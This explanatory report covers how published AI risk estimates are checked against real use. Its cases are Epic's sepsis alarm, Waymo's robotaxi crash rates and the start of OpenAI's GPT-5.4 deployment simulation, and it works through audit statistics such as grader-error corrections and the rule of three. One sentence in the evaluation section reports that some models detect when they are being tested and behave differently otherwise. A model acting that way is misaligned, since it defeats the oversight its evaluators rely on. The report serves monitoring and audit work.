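# Checking published AI risk estimates against how AI systems are actually used

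## What it means to check a risk estimate against actual use

AI companies, academic researchers and forecasters publish estimates of how often AI systems will misbehave or cause harm. An estimate may be a number, a range, an upper limit or a single word such as "low". Checking it against actual use means comparing it with what happened after people began to rely on the system. In a well-documented early case, researchers tested a software company's claims about its sepsis alarm in American hospitals.

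### The Epic sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection that can damage organs. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* cites a government figure that one in three patients who die in a US hospital has sepsis. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often cannot be sure that a patient has sepsis while it is developing. More than half of US hospitals and health systems use software from Epic Systems. In 2018 the company released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Staff get an alert when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

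Epic's information sheet put the model's "area under the curve" (AUC) between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC measures how well a model ranks people. Here, it is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the claim on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's health system between December 2018 and October 2019. The model's AUC was 0.63. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), yet it still raised alerts for 18% of all patients, and only about one alert in eight was right. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had failed to treat with antibiotics in time.

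The gap came mostly from how each side defined sepsis and its onset. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and excluded scores that the model produced after a clinician had acted. Epic's method could therefore credit the model with predicting sepsis that a doctor had already spotted. Tech Brew (2021) quoted Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, as saying, "It's essentially trying to predict what physicians are already doing." Epic replied that the researchers' hypothetical scenario lacked the required validation. Singh told the University of Michigan that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently. That is generous to Epic, but both figures can be correct because they measure different things. A hospital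 buying an alarm needs the Michigan team's figure, which measures how well the model detects sepsis before a clinician acts.

Later studies at other hospitals mostly supported the Michigan team's findings. A 2026 meta-analysis, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled three of them, with 922,754 subjects, and found an AUC of 0.65. But *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results at individual sites have ranged from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83.

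Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86, so this time its claim held up. The alert burden remained high. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. On Epic's advice, the test also left out patients without a blood count who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. Epic reported that 731 hospitals were running the new version by August 2025. More than 100 organisations were still running the old one.

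### Hazard, exposure, harm and risk

A hazard is something that could cause harm, such as a chatbot encouraging self-harm. Harm is the resulting injury to a person, property or an institution. Exposure is the amount of use in which the hazard could cause harm, measured in a unit that suits the system, such as miles for a driverless car, conversations or users for a chatbot, or actions for an AI agent that operates software on someone's behalf. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) takes the same definition of risk from the international standards on product safety.

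Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, write the definition as a formula. List every possible outcome ω, give each a probability p(ω) and a magnitude of harm L(ω), and add up the products:

R = Σ L(ω) × p(ω)

Counting events in a log tests only the probabilities in the formula. A company could forecast the number of bad conversations perfectly and still be badly wrong about how much damage each one does. Checking the damage requires following up on what happened to people afterwards. The probabilities also depend on who uses the system and for what, so an estimate for a coding assistant does not carry over to a companion app that runs on the same model.

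Exposure, or the amount of use, matters because rates and totals can move in opposite directions. If one conversation in 100,000 goes wrong, a service has ten bad conversations a day at a million daily conversations and a thousand at a hundred million. If a new model halves the rate but use triples, total harm will still rise. Calculating a rate from a count of incidents requires a denominator, which is the total amount of use in which those incidents were counted.

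### How an audit differs from an evaluation and from monitoring

In pre-deployment evaluation, developers run their models on prepared tasks and score the results before release. This catches many problems, but *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives several reasons why it cannot establish how a system will behave in use. The tests take place in controlled conditions, and real users do things that no tester thought of. The same input can produce different outputs on different runs. Some models can also detect that they are being evaluated, so they may behave differently at other times.

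Rao and colleagues define monitoring broadly, as any type of measurement made once a system is in at least partial operation. They sort it into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure provides steady service, how people interact with it, whether it resists attack and misuse, whether it complies with the law, and what large-scale effects it has. The company that runs the system usually does the monitoring, and it can do so without having predicted anything. Even a team that made a forecast may monitor a system for a year without checking whether the forecast was right. Participants at NIST's workshops, which drew on about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, raised this problem when they asked whether anyone had established performance baselines. They also wanted thresholds that would trigger a review when a system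 strayed from those baselines.

In an audit, someone other than the people who made a stated claim examines it against evidence and reports a finding. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) uses "auditing" more broadly, for continuing oversight across a system's whole life. The narrower sense is more useful for testing estimates because it separates the claim, the evidence and the judge. Monitoring can supply the evidence for an audit but does not replace it.

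The idea of checking risk estimates against actual outcomes is routine in older fields. Ziosi and colleagues point out that IEC 31010, the international standard on risk assessment techniques, has a clause on comparing predicted with actual outcomes and another on independent review of the analysis. The AI industry lacks the practice. Medical AI is only a little ahead. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release.

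### Which estimates a record can contradict

Published estimates differ a great deal in how much they expose their makers to being wrong. The figures in this table are invented.

| Kind of estimate | Example | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | 10 in every 100,000 conversations will contain the behaviour | A measured rate clearly above or below 10 |
| Upper limit | Fewer than 1 in 100,000 will | A measured rate clearly above 1 |
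| Conditional probability | If a user tries to defeat the safeguard, the attempt succeeds 2% of the time | A different success rate among known attempts |
| Rating in words | The risk is "low" | Nothing, until someone attaches a number |

An estimated rate is the easiest kind of estimate to test because it can prove either too high or too low. OpenAI's forecasts for its model GPT-5.4, which the company fixed before release and checked afterwards, were rates. An upper limit is wrong only if the actual rate exceeds it, and an auditor who finds no events has supported the limit only if the sample was large enough.

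Conditional probabilities, such as the chance that an attempt to defeat a safeguard succeeds, are harder to check. The denominator is the number of attempts, and people don't announce when they make one. A company that counts only the attempts it detected will tend to miss the successful ones, since success includes avoiding detection. Estimates of AI-assisted catastrophe also tend to be conditional, because catastrophes are too rare to count.

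Risk ratings in words are common, and regulators accept them. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows a developer to express a risk as "moderate" or "critical", as a pair such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high", or as a percentage range with a range of damage in euros, which is the only one of the three that could turn out false.

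A numerical range is a more informative risk estimate than a word such as "low", though there is a decent argument for words. Numbers can suggest more precision than anyone has, some harms, such as discrimination, are hard to measure, and there are no historical data on others, such as loss of control over an AI system. But a range can be as wide as the uncertainty requires and still be wrong, which makes it informative. "Low" leaves out even more of the uncertainty than a number does, and it doesn't show whether the author means that the event is unlikely or that it would not matter much.

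Suppose a developer writes that the risk of its chatbot encouraging self-harm is low. No record could contradict this until the developer specified what a reply must contain to count, the population, the unit being counted, the period, and the number that "low" stands for. The estimate might then be "In the first 90 days after public release, fewer than 5 in 100,000 conversations with adult users will contain a reply that encourages self-harm, as labelled by two clinicians using a written definition." If "low" also described severity, the developer would need a second statement about how many of those conversations precede an actual injury.

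### What every check needs

The first requirement is that the developer fix the forecast before seeing the data. Otherwise, the developer can reword it to fit. A dated publication is enough to prevent this, provided that it includes the definitions as well as the number.

The claim then needs a defined population and period, and a defined unit for the auditor to count. The choice of unit can affect a result more than changing the model. In the 2026 data from Wong and colleagues, the new sepsis model's AUC at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta was 0.90 when each hospital visit counted once, and 0.76 when each of the model's repeated scores over the whole stay counted separately. An auditor of a chatbot similarly has to choose whether to count messages, conversations or users.

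The next step is measurement, which requires a procedure for deciding which cases count as events. Epic used billing codes to identify sepsis patients and the Michigan team used clinical criteria, so they counted different sets of patients. For chatbots, the procedure is usually a grader, an AI model instructed to label whether a conversation contains a given behaviour. Graders make mistakes, and when a behaviour is rare, those mistakes can outnumber the real cases.

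The parties also need a rule for comparison. A dispute over COMPAS, a tool US courts have used to predict reoffending, shows why. The news organisation ProPublica found that the tool wrongly marked Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones. The developer answered that the tool was well calibrated, meaning a given score corresponded to the same likelihood of reoffending in each group. Vadlamani and colleagues observe that both sides could argue from the same data because nobody had specified beforehand which standard of fairness applied.

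Dolin and colleagues offer a template for such a rule. Let M₀ be a model's performance before release, M₁ its performance afterwards, and τ the largest acceptable drop. The auditor starts by assuming that the drop is acceptable (M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ), and rejects that assumption only if the data would be very surprising were it true. The auditor decides in advance how surprising the data must be and what chance of missing a real decline to accept. Dolin and colleagues wrote this for models that make clinical predictions and deliberately excluded chatbots, but the same structure applies if a forecast rate replaces M₀.

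The template is biased toward the developer because it treats the developer's claim as true by default. A small sample will nearly always fail to reject that claim, which is not the same as supporting it. When a company claims that the rate of something dangerous is below some limit, the auditor should instead assume that the true rate is above the limit until the data show otherwise.

Last, someone independent has to apply the rule. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early AI audits in which the developer chose the assessor, paid for the work, set its scope and in some cases could veto publication of bad results. Independent auditors also usually have less access to the system. Vadlamani and colleagues rank possible auditors by their level of access. A company's own teams have full access, outside auditors under contract and regulators have partial or sometimes full access, and academics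 and ordinary users can only try inputs and look at outputs. The Michigan team avoided this problem because the hospital that ran Epic's model held both the scores and the patients' outcomes. With a chatbot, the developer typically holds the conversations, and often nobody has data on the outcomes.

### The three kinds of record

Ziosi and colleagues divide the available information about AI systems in use into three categories. One category, model usage data, describes where and how people deploy a model, by industry, country or type of application. These data are the natural source of denominators for calculating rates. Few developers publish them, so outsiders often have to reconstruct them from surveys and voluntary reports. They also don't record whether any particular use went well.

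Application usage data include activity logs, user feedback and reports of flaws from the products people use. An auditor can find and count misbehaviour in these data, but the logs don't record what happens outside the application. A transcript may show that a chatbot gave someone dangerous advice, but not whether the person followed it. Many companies hold these logs, they keep them in different ways, and privacy law or promises to customers may prevent them from sharing. A developer that sells access to its model may know no more than an outsider about what its customers' products do with it.

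Incident and impact data record harm that has already happened. The voluntary AI Incident Database and the incident monitor of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, collect such cases, and field studies of users add some depth. But these collections are selective. One participant in the NIST workshops complained that incidents "are so dependent on news coverage", and Rao and colleagues also cite research showing that each database applies its own criteria for what to include. If entries double from one year to the next, that could reflect twice the harm, twice the use or twice as many journalists covering the subject, and no one can tell which without a denominator.

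So a full test of a risk estimate needs all three to cover the same population over the same period, which they rarely do. Ziosi and colleagues list how to collect and link them as an unsolved problem. Most checks use only application logs, so they test how often a behaviour occurs (its prevalence), and the resulting harm has to be inferred.

### The arithmetic

The basic tool is the observed-to-expected ratio, which is the number of events found in use divided by the number the estimate implied. A ratio of 1 means the estimate was right on average, and a ratio of 2 means there were twice as many events as forecast. Medical researchers use this ratio routinely. *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis*, which concerns a tool for family doctors, gives ratios of 1.4 and 1.5 for two versions of the tool in one group of Dutch hospital patients, so sepsis was 40% to 50% more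 common there than the tool predicted. Yet both versions ranked patients by risk well, with AUC-type scores of 0.80 and 0.84. A model can therefore rank people well and still get the overall level of risk wrong, and the overall level is what matters for most published AI risk estimates.

Any count of events depends partly on chance. If events occur independently and at a steady rate, the count in a sample follows a Poisson distribution, from which standard software can calculate a 95% interval. For counts above 20 or so, the interval is approximately the count plus or minus twice its square root. If an auditor expects 1 event and finds 3, the ratio of observed to expected events is 3, but its interval runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the forecast could still be right. If the auditor expects 20 and finds 60, the ratio is again 3, but the interval runs from 2.3 to 3.9, and chance alone would rarely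 produce so large a gap. These intervals are too narrow if events cluster, as when one troubled user accounts for a dozen of the conversations. Counting users is then safer.

An auditor who finds no events can still set an upper limit on the true rate. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing no events in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of roughly 3/n, known as the "rule of three". After 200,000 conversations without an event, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1.5 per 100,000. To support a claim of less than one in a million, the auditor would need three million conversations without an event.

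Then there are the grader's mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a grader flags, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that it correctly leaves alone. The flags in any sample are a mixture of true cases caught and harmless ones flagged by mistake:

flagged share = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that epidemiologists know as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

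true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a developer forecasts 10 bad conversations per 100,000. An auditor draws a random sample of 200,000 conversations, which should contain about 20 bad ones if the forecast is right, and the grader flags 60. The raw rate is 30 per 100,000, three times the forecast, and the Poisson interval seems to rule out chance as the explanation.

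But the grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.98%, so it wrongly flags 2 in every 10,000 harmless conversations, or about 40 in this sample. That leaves about 20 real flags among the 60. Since the grader catches only 80% of true cases, 20 real flags imply about 25 true cases, or 12.5 per 100,000. The formula gives the same answer: (0.0003 + 0.9998 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.9998 − 1) = 0.0001 / 0.7998, or 0.000125. The observed-to-expected ratio falls from 3 to 1.25. Applying the formula to the Poisson interval for the 60 flags gives a range of about 4 to 23 per 100,000, which includes the forecast of 10.

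Now let the specificity be off by one hundredth of a percentage point.

| Specificity | False flags expected | True flags left | Corrected rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 20 | 40 | 25 |
| 99.98% | 40 | 20 | 12.5 |
| 99.97% | 60 | 0 | 0 |

If the grader's specificity is 99.97%, false positives would account for all 60 flags, and the corrected rate is zero. Depending on the specificity, the same 60 flags could mean that the developer's forecast was off by a factor of 2.5, that it was about right, or that the behaviour never happened. At 99.96%, the formula returns a negative rate, so at least one of the inputs must be wrong.

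Measuring specificity this finely takes a very large number of labelled examples. Among 100,000 conversations known to be harmless, a grader with 99.98% specificity makes about 20 mistakes and one with 99.97% makes about 30, and chance alone can easily produce that difference. If privacy rules allow it, having people read the 60 flagged conversations and check which flags are correct takes far less work. This removes the false flags but not the cases the grader missed. There are roughly five of those among the 199,940 unflagged conversations, and reading a random thousand would give about a one in forty chance of finding any. Auditors therefore have to estimate sensitivity from known bad examples, often artificial ones, and hope that real cases look similar. Dolin and colleagues face the same shortage of reliable labels in medicine, where the true diagnosis may arrive late or never.

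All of these intervals assume that the auditor checks once, using a sample size fixed in advance, but companies that monitor their systems check continually. A test with a 5% error rate wrongly rejects a correct forecast one time in twenty, so a company that runs it every month on fresh data has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. Repeatedly checking a growing dataset is no safer. An auditor who keeps checking until the interval excludes the forecast will eventually reject it, even if it is exactly right, and one who wants good news can stop when the figures look good.

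The simplest remedy is to fix the number of looks in advance and divide the permitted error among them, so that twelve monthly looks get about 0.4% each. Another is to use "anytime-valid" methods, whose error guarantee holds no matter when the analyst stops. Dolin and colleagues recommend them where many monitors run at once, and Banerjee and Raju describe a recent version that combines many machine-made labels with a few true ones to keep a running lower bound on the risk. Anytime-valid methods give a wider interval at any given moment, so a real problem takes longer to show.

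## Driverless taxis: crash reports against published safety claims

Driverless taxis are one of the few AI products for which nearly all the data needed to check a safety claim is available. US regulators require operators to report crashes, the largest operator, Waymo (originally Google's self-driving car project), publishes its mileage, and police records show how often people crash in the same cities. Waymo claims that its cars have far fewer harmful crashes than human drivers. The claim holds up well, although the size of the advantage depends a lot on how one calculates the human crash rate.

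### What companies must report

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, served a Standing General Order on 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech (2021). The order required them to report crashes of vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance. NHTSA wanted early notice of possible defects, not data for comparing robotaxis with human drivers, and researchers who use the reports for that comparison have had to clean the data heavily.

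NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in effect since 16 June 2025, requires a company to report a crash on a public road if the automated driving system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. The company has five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag, leads to a tow-away, or involves a vehicle striking a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. It must report other crashes monthly if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. It must also report crashes below that amount if its vehicle was the only one involved or struck something. Fines run up to $27,874 per violation per day.

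The original order set a 24-hour reporting deadline and had no damage threshold. The law firm Sidley judged in *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* that the 2025 amendment kept the order's basic structure but significantly eased some of its requirements. If a human driver gently bumps a stationary robotaxi, the operator may no longer have to report it. A fall in crash reports after June 2025 could therefore reflect the new threshold rather than better driving.

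Companies can ask NHTSA to keep confidential the automation version, whether the vehicle was operating within the conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative of the crash. They do not have to report mileage or fleet size. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that the published counts are not adjusted for either, so the federal data alone cannot be used to calculate crash rates.

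### Waymo's figures

Waymo voluntarily publishes a comparison of its crash rates with human benchmarks. The latest peer-reviewed version, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles and sorts crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections.

Waymo uses the same methods for the figures on its website. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table shows the number of Waymo cars in each kind of crash and the number expected if human drivers had driven the same distance.

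| Outcome | Expected for humans | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

The counts are derived from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals apply the Poisson method to those counts and treat the human figure as exact, so they account for chance but not for errors in the human benchmark. Waymo needs a police report to classify an injury as serious and marks the case "unknown" until it gets one, so the count of three could still rise.

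Waymo's advantage over the benchmark varies by type of crash. It had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark, and 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93 expected. The advantage is smallest for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 compared with 169 expected, and these make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

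The benchmark takes five steps.

1. Waymo starts with police crash records and annual mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways.
2. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A robotaxi fleet's crash rate is the second kind. Across the US in 2022 there were 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so using the wrong one would make a robotaxi look almost twice as dangerous.
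3. For injury crashes, it adds the ones that nobody reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that these are 32% of the total, which means dividing the police figure by 0.68. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes.
4. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile.
5. It multiplies the resulting rate by its own mileage. For injury crashes, 3.77 per million miles over 271.3 million miles gives the 1,024 in the table, after rounding.

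Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports it files with NHTSA, regardless of fault, and includes injuries to anyone involved. It excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car or the car was legally parked, because the car would not be counted in police data in either case.

### An outside recalculation

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research organisation, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024, covering all operators. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers then excluded incidents that took place off public roads, had the automation switched off or were not really crashes, such as a car being struck by a parking gate, which left 736. They read each narrative and asked whether a reasonable person would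 have reported the incident to the police. The answer was yes or maybe for 159 (22%), 64 of which involved a Waymo with no driver.

Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million driverless miles by then, with 1.28 such crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (ratio 0.32, 95% interval 0.25 to 0.40). Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. Waymo's cars also ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often, though that figure is based on only two crashes. There were three collisions with cyclists, and the interval for that ratio, 0.38 to 3.69, is too wide to tell whether Waymo did better or worse than human drivers.

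This recalculation is only partly independent, because Waymo supplied the mileage and wrote the crash narratives that the IIHS researchers read. There is some evidence that the wording of such narratives affects how crashes are classified. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to code the narratives of every operator that reports to NHTSA. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. The model identified only 7 of these from the text, which Jang attributes to the way operators describe their crashes.

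Teoh and colleagues consider their count conservative because the police were involved in only 68% of the crashes rated as clearly reportable. But the police were also involved in 16% of the 577 crashes rated as too minor to report. Across all three ratings, the police were involved in about 180 crashes, compared with the 159 that the researchers counted. If the same proportion held for Waymo's driverless cars, the reduction would be about 64% instead of 68%, which doesn't change the conclusion.

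Insurance claims provide a way to compare safety without relying on police reports. The reinsurance company Swiss Re led a study with Waymo that compared liability claims over 3.8 million miles. Waymo reports that property damage claims were 76% less frequent than for human drivers and that bodily injury claims were "completely eliminated". That phrase is too strong because, by the rule of three, no claims in 3.8 million miles shows only that the true rate is below about 0.8 per million miles. A follow-up over 25 million miles is more convincing. It found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims.

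### San Francisco and the choice of benchmark

The IIHS result varies a lot by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix and 71% below it in Los Angeles, but only 35% below it in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly above the human rate, based on only two crashes. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that San Francisco's figure might reflect inconsistencies in judging which crashes people would report. The human benchmark probably matters more than those inconsistencies. Here are the two sets of human injury-crash rates per million miles, both with Waymo's correction for unreported crashes.

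| City | From IIHS data | Waymo's benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.87 | 6.71 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles the two methods agree almost exactly, even though they cover different periods. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is more than three times as high, probably because IIHS averaged over the whole urbanised area while Waymo gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive. Waymo's approach is better in principle, because people who drive mostly in a crowded city centre have more crashes than people who drive in a suburb. But San Francisco accounts for more than half of the injury crashes in Waymo's benchmark, so the national result depends heavily on how well the weighting works there. Using the IIHS figure for San Francisco instead lowers the overall reduction in injury crashes from 82%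 to about 71%. Waymo has published the mileage and crash data by small area, so outsiders can check the weighting.

The correction for unreported crashes matters less. It relies on a national estimate, which Waymo concedes may not fit its cities. Without the correction, but with Waymo's own weighting, the reduction is 74%. Without the correction or the weighting in San Francisco, it is 57%. That comparison is unfair to Waymo, which must report even alleged injuries, so 57% is a reasonable lower bound.

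### Other objections

Neither comparison covers freeways, where Waymo has driven few miles, and none of its cities gets much snow. The mileage data also don't allow an adjustment for the time of day, which may bias the comparisons against Waymo. In the IIHS sample, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers, and crash rates are generally higher late at night.

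Another complaint is that the average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo replies that it is measuring the change from the status quo, and that nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Comparisons with two narrower groups of drivers are partial substitutes. In the larger insurance study, Waymo also had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers of recent car models. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Waymo also had a lower crash rate than human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco.

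Robotaxis also drive empty. In the IIHS sample, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes happened with nobody in the car, so there were fewer people to hurt. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the difference between driverless and human-driven cars in how often a crash causes an injury. Waymo points out that airbag crashes have fallen by as much as injury crashes, and airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside. This is good evidence that empty cars don't explain the whole reduction in injuries, but they do explain part of it.

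Waymo changes its software regularly, but its safety figures combine every release because splitting them would leave too few crashes to analyse. Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes at about 170 million miles and reports 82% now, so the most recent 100 million miles must have gone about as well as the earlier ones. A release that made the cars as dangerous as human drivers would show up quickly, because at 4 million miles a week it would cause about 15 injury crashes in its first week instead of the usual three. But human drivers would have less than one serious-injury crash over that weekly mileage, so a release that made only the worst crashes more common could go unnoticed for months.

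### What the mileage can show about deaths

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove that they kill fewer people than human drivers do. Americans were then dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the distance that driverless cars would need to cover without a death is 3 divided by that rate:

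3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

Driving 275 million miles without a death would show, with 95% confidence, that a fleet's true death rate is below the national average. Waymo's cars have driven almost that far, 271.3 million miles, but they have been in at least one fatal crash. In January 2025, a speeding driver hit several vehicles stopped in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. Waymo did not cause the crash, but the death still counts in a comparison that ignores fault. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

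Fatal crashes are slightly easier to test against a local benchmark. In the data that Teoh and colleagues collected, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, they would have been in about six over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. The difference would be statistically significant only if Waymo had been in no more than one. Waymo does not publish fatal crashes as a separate category and says it hasn't driven enough miles to draw a conclusion about them. The data do support a claim about serious injuries and deaths combined, where the difference between 3 crashes and 58 is unlikely to be due to chance.

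### School buses

A low average can also hide a specific hazard. In autumn 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, found that Waymo's cars were driving past stopped school buses, which is illegal because children may be crossing the road. Cameras on the buses had recorded about 20 violations since the start of the school year. NHTSA had already opened an investigation after a video showed a Waymo doing the same thing in Atlanta. Waymo updated its software, but the district recorded more violations afterward. In December the company issued a recall, in this case a software fix, for more than 3,000 vehicles.

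Crash statistics could not have revealed that Waymos were passing stopped school buses. Passing a bus without causing a collision is not a crash under NHTSA's definition, so it doesn't have to be reported. Even if a car had hit a child, Waymo would have had 8 pedestrian injury crashes instead of 7, and the reduction would have gone from 93% to 91%. The right denominator for this hazard is the number of times a Waymo meets a stopped school bus. The school district, which had its own cameras and an interest in this particular danger, found the pattern.

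### Operators that do not publish mileage

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, accounts for 53 of the 736 crashes in the IIHS study, and the researchers rated 10 of those 53 as reportable or possibly reportable. Whether that is a good record depends on how far Zoox's cars drove. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so a comparable crash rate can't be calculated for Zoox or the other companies.

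Teoh and colleagues found redactions in nearly all the crash narratives, and companies had blacked out some entirely. Without a narrative, an outsider often can't judge how serious a crash was or who hit whom. The researchers want NHTSA to ban complete redaction and require companies to report monthly mileage by location. They also warn that reading every narrative by hand will become impossible as fleets grow. The institute's president, David Harkey, said the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

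Jang's study needs no mileage data because it compares the mix of crash types rather than crash rates, so it can include every operator. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers, between 0.19 and 0.56 times as large depending on the definitions. In rear-end crashes, the automated car was also much less likely to be the one that ran into the other. This held when Jang left out the dominant operator, though on far fewer crashes. But a company whose cars had twice as many crashes of every type would have the same mix, so comparing how often cars crash still requires mileage.

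In the federal data, towing is a misleading measure of severity because it makes robotaxi crashes look worse than they are. Jang counted 791 crashes after which only the automated car was towed and 159 after which the other vehicle was. This is probably because operators collect any car that can't resume driving by itself, however light the damage.

### Expert panels in place of rates

Most AI products have neither compulsory incident reports nor a published measure of use. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes borrowing from epidemiology, where officials often have to act on incomplete case counts. A panel of experts would use the available incidents, statistical models and their knowledge of the technology to declare which of six phases a type of harm has reached. The phases run from no evidence of the harm, through rare occurrence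 and rapid expansion, to a harm that is widespread and uncontrolled, then widespread but controlled, and finally rare and controlled. Each phase would come with suitable policies, such as closer monitoring or compulsory audits.

Self-driving cars were chosen as the test case because California requires companies testing them to report collisions within ten days and mileage every year. These reports provided a nearly accurate record to compare with the AI Incident Database, which relies on media reports. The correlation between the two sources' monthly counts was only 0.12. When a statistical rule was used to assign a phase to each month, the sources agreed 15% of the time, compared with 10% expected by chance. This is strong evidence against using news coverage to infer trends in risk.

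The evidence that experts would do better is much weaker. The researchers reasoned through the case themselves instead of convening a panel. From the media reports, they picked out Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, the arrival of its competitor Cruise in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023. They presumably knew this history already. They acknowledge that these events also mark changes in the amount of driverless driving, not in how dangerous each mile was. To draw conclusions about the danger per mile, they assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so that incidents rise and fall with mileage. An audit should test that assumption, and a panel that started from it would probably miss a software release that made the cars less safe.

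## GPT-5.4: forecasts of misbehaviour fixed before release and checked after it

The developer of a chatbot usually holds the only record of its conversations. OpenAI has used its ChatGPT records to forecast how often a new model would misbehave, and then to check the forecasts after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and tests it on GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. Most of the forecasts were within a factor of two of the rates OpenAI later measured. Overall, though, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave at the same rate as the previous model.

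### How deployment simulation works

Most safety tests use prompts chosen for their difficulty. Such tests can show that a model can fail, but not how often it will, because real users rarely send prompts like these. OpenAI's alternative, which it calls deployment simulation, uses the new model to replay real conversations.

1. The team draws a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the old model, which for GPT-5.4 was GPT-5.2.
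2. It cuts each conversation off after the sampled message and discards the rest, including the old model's reply.
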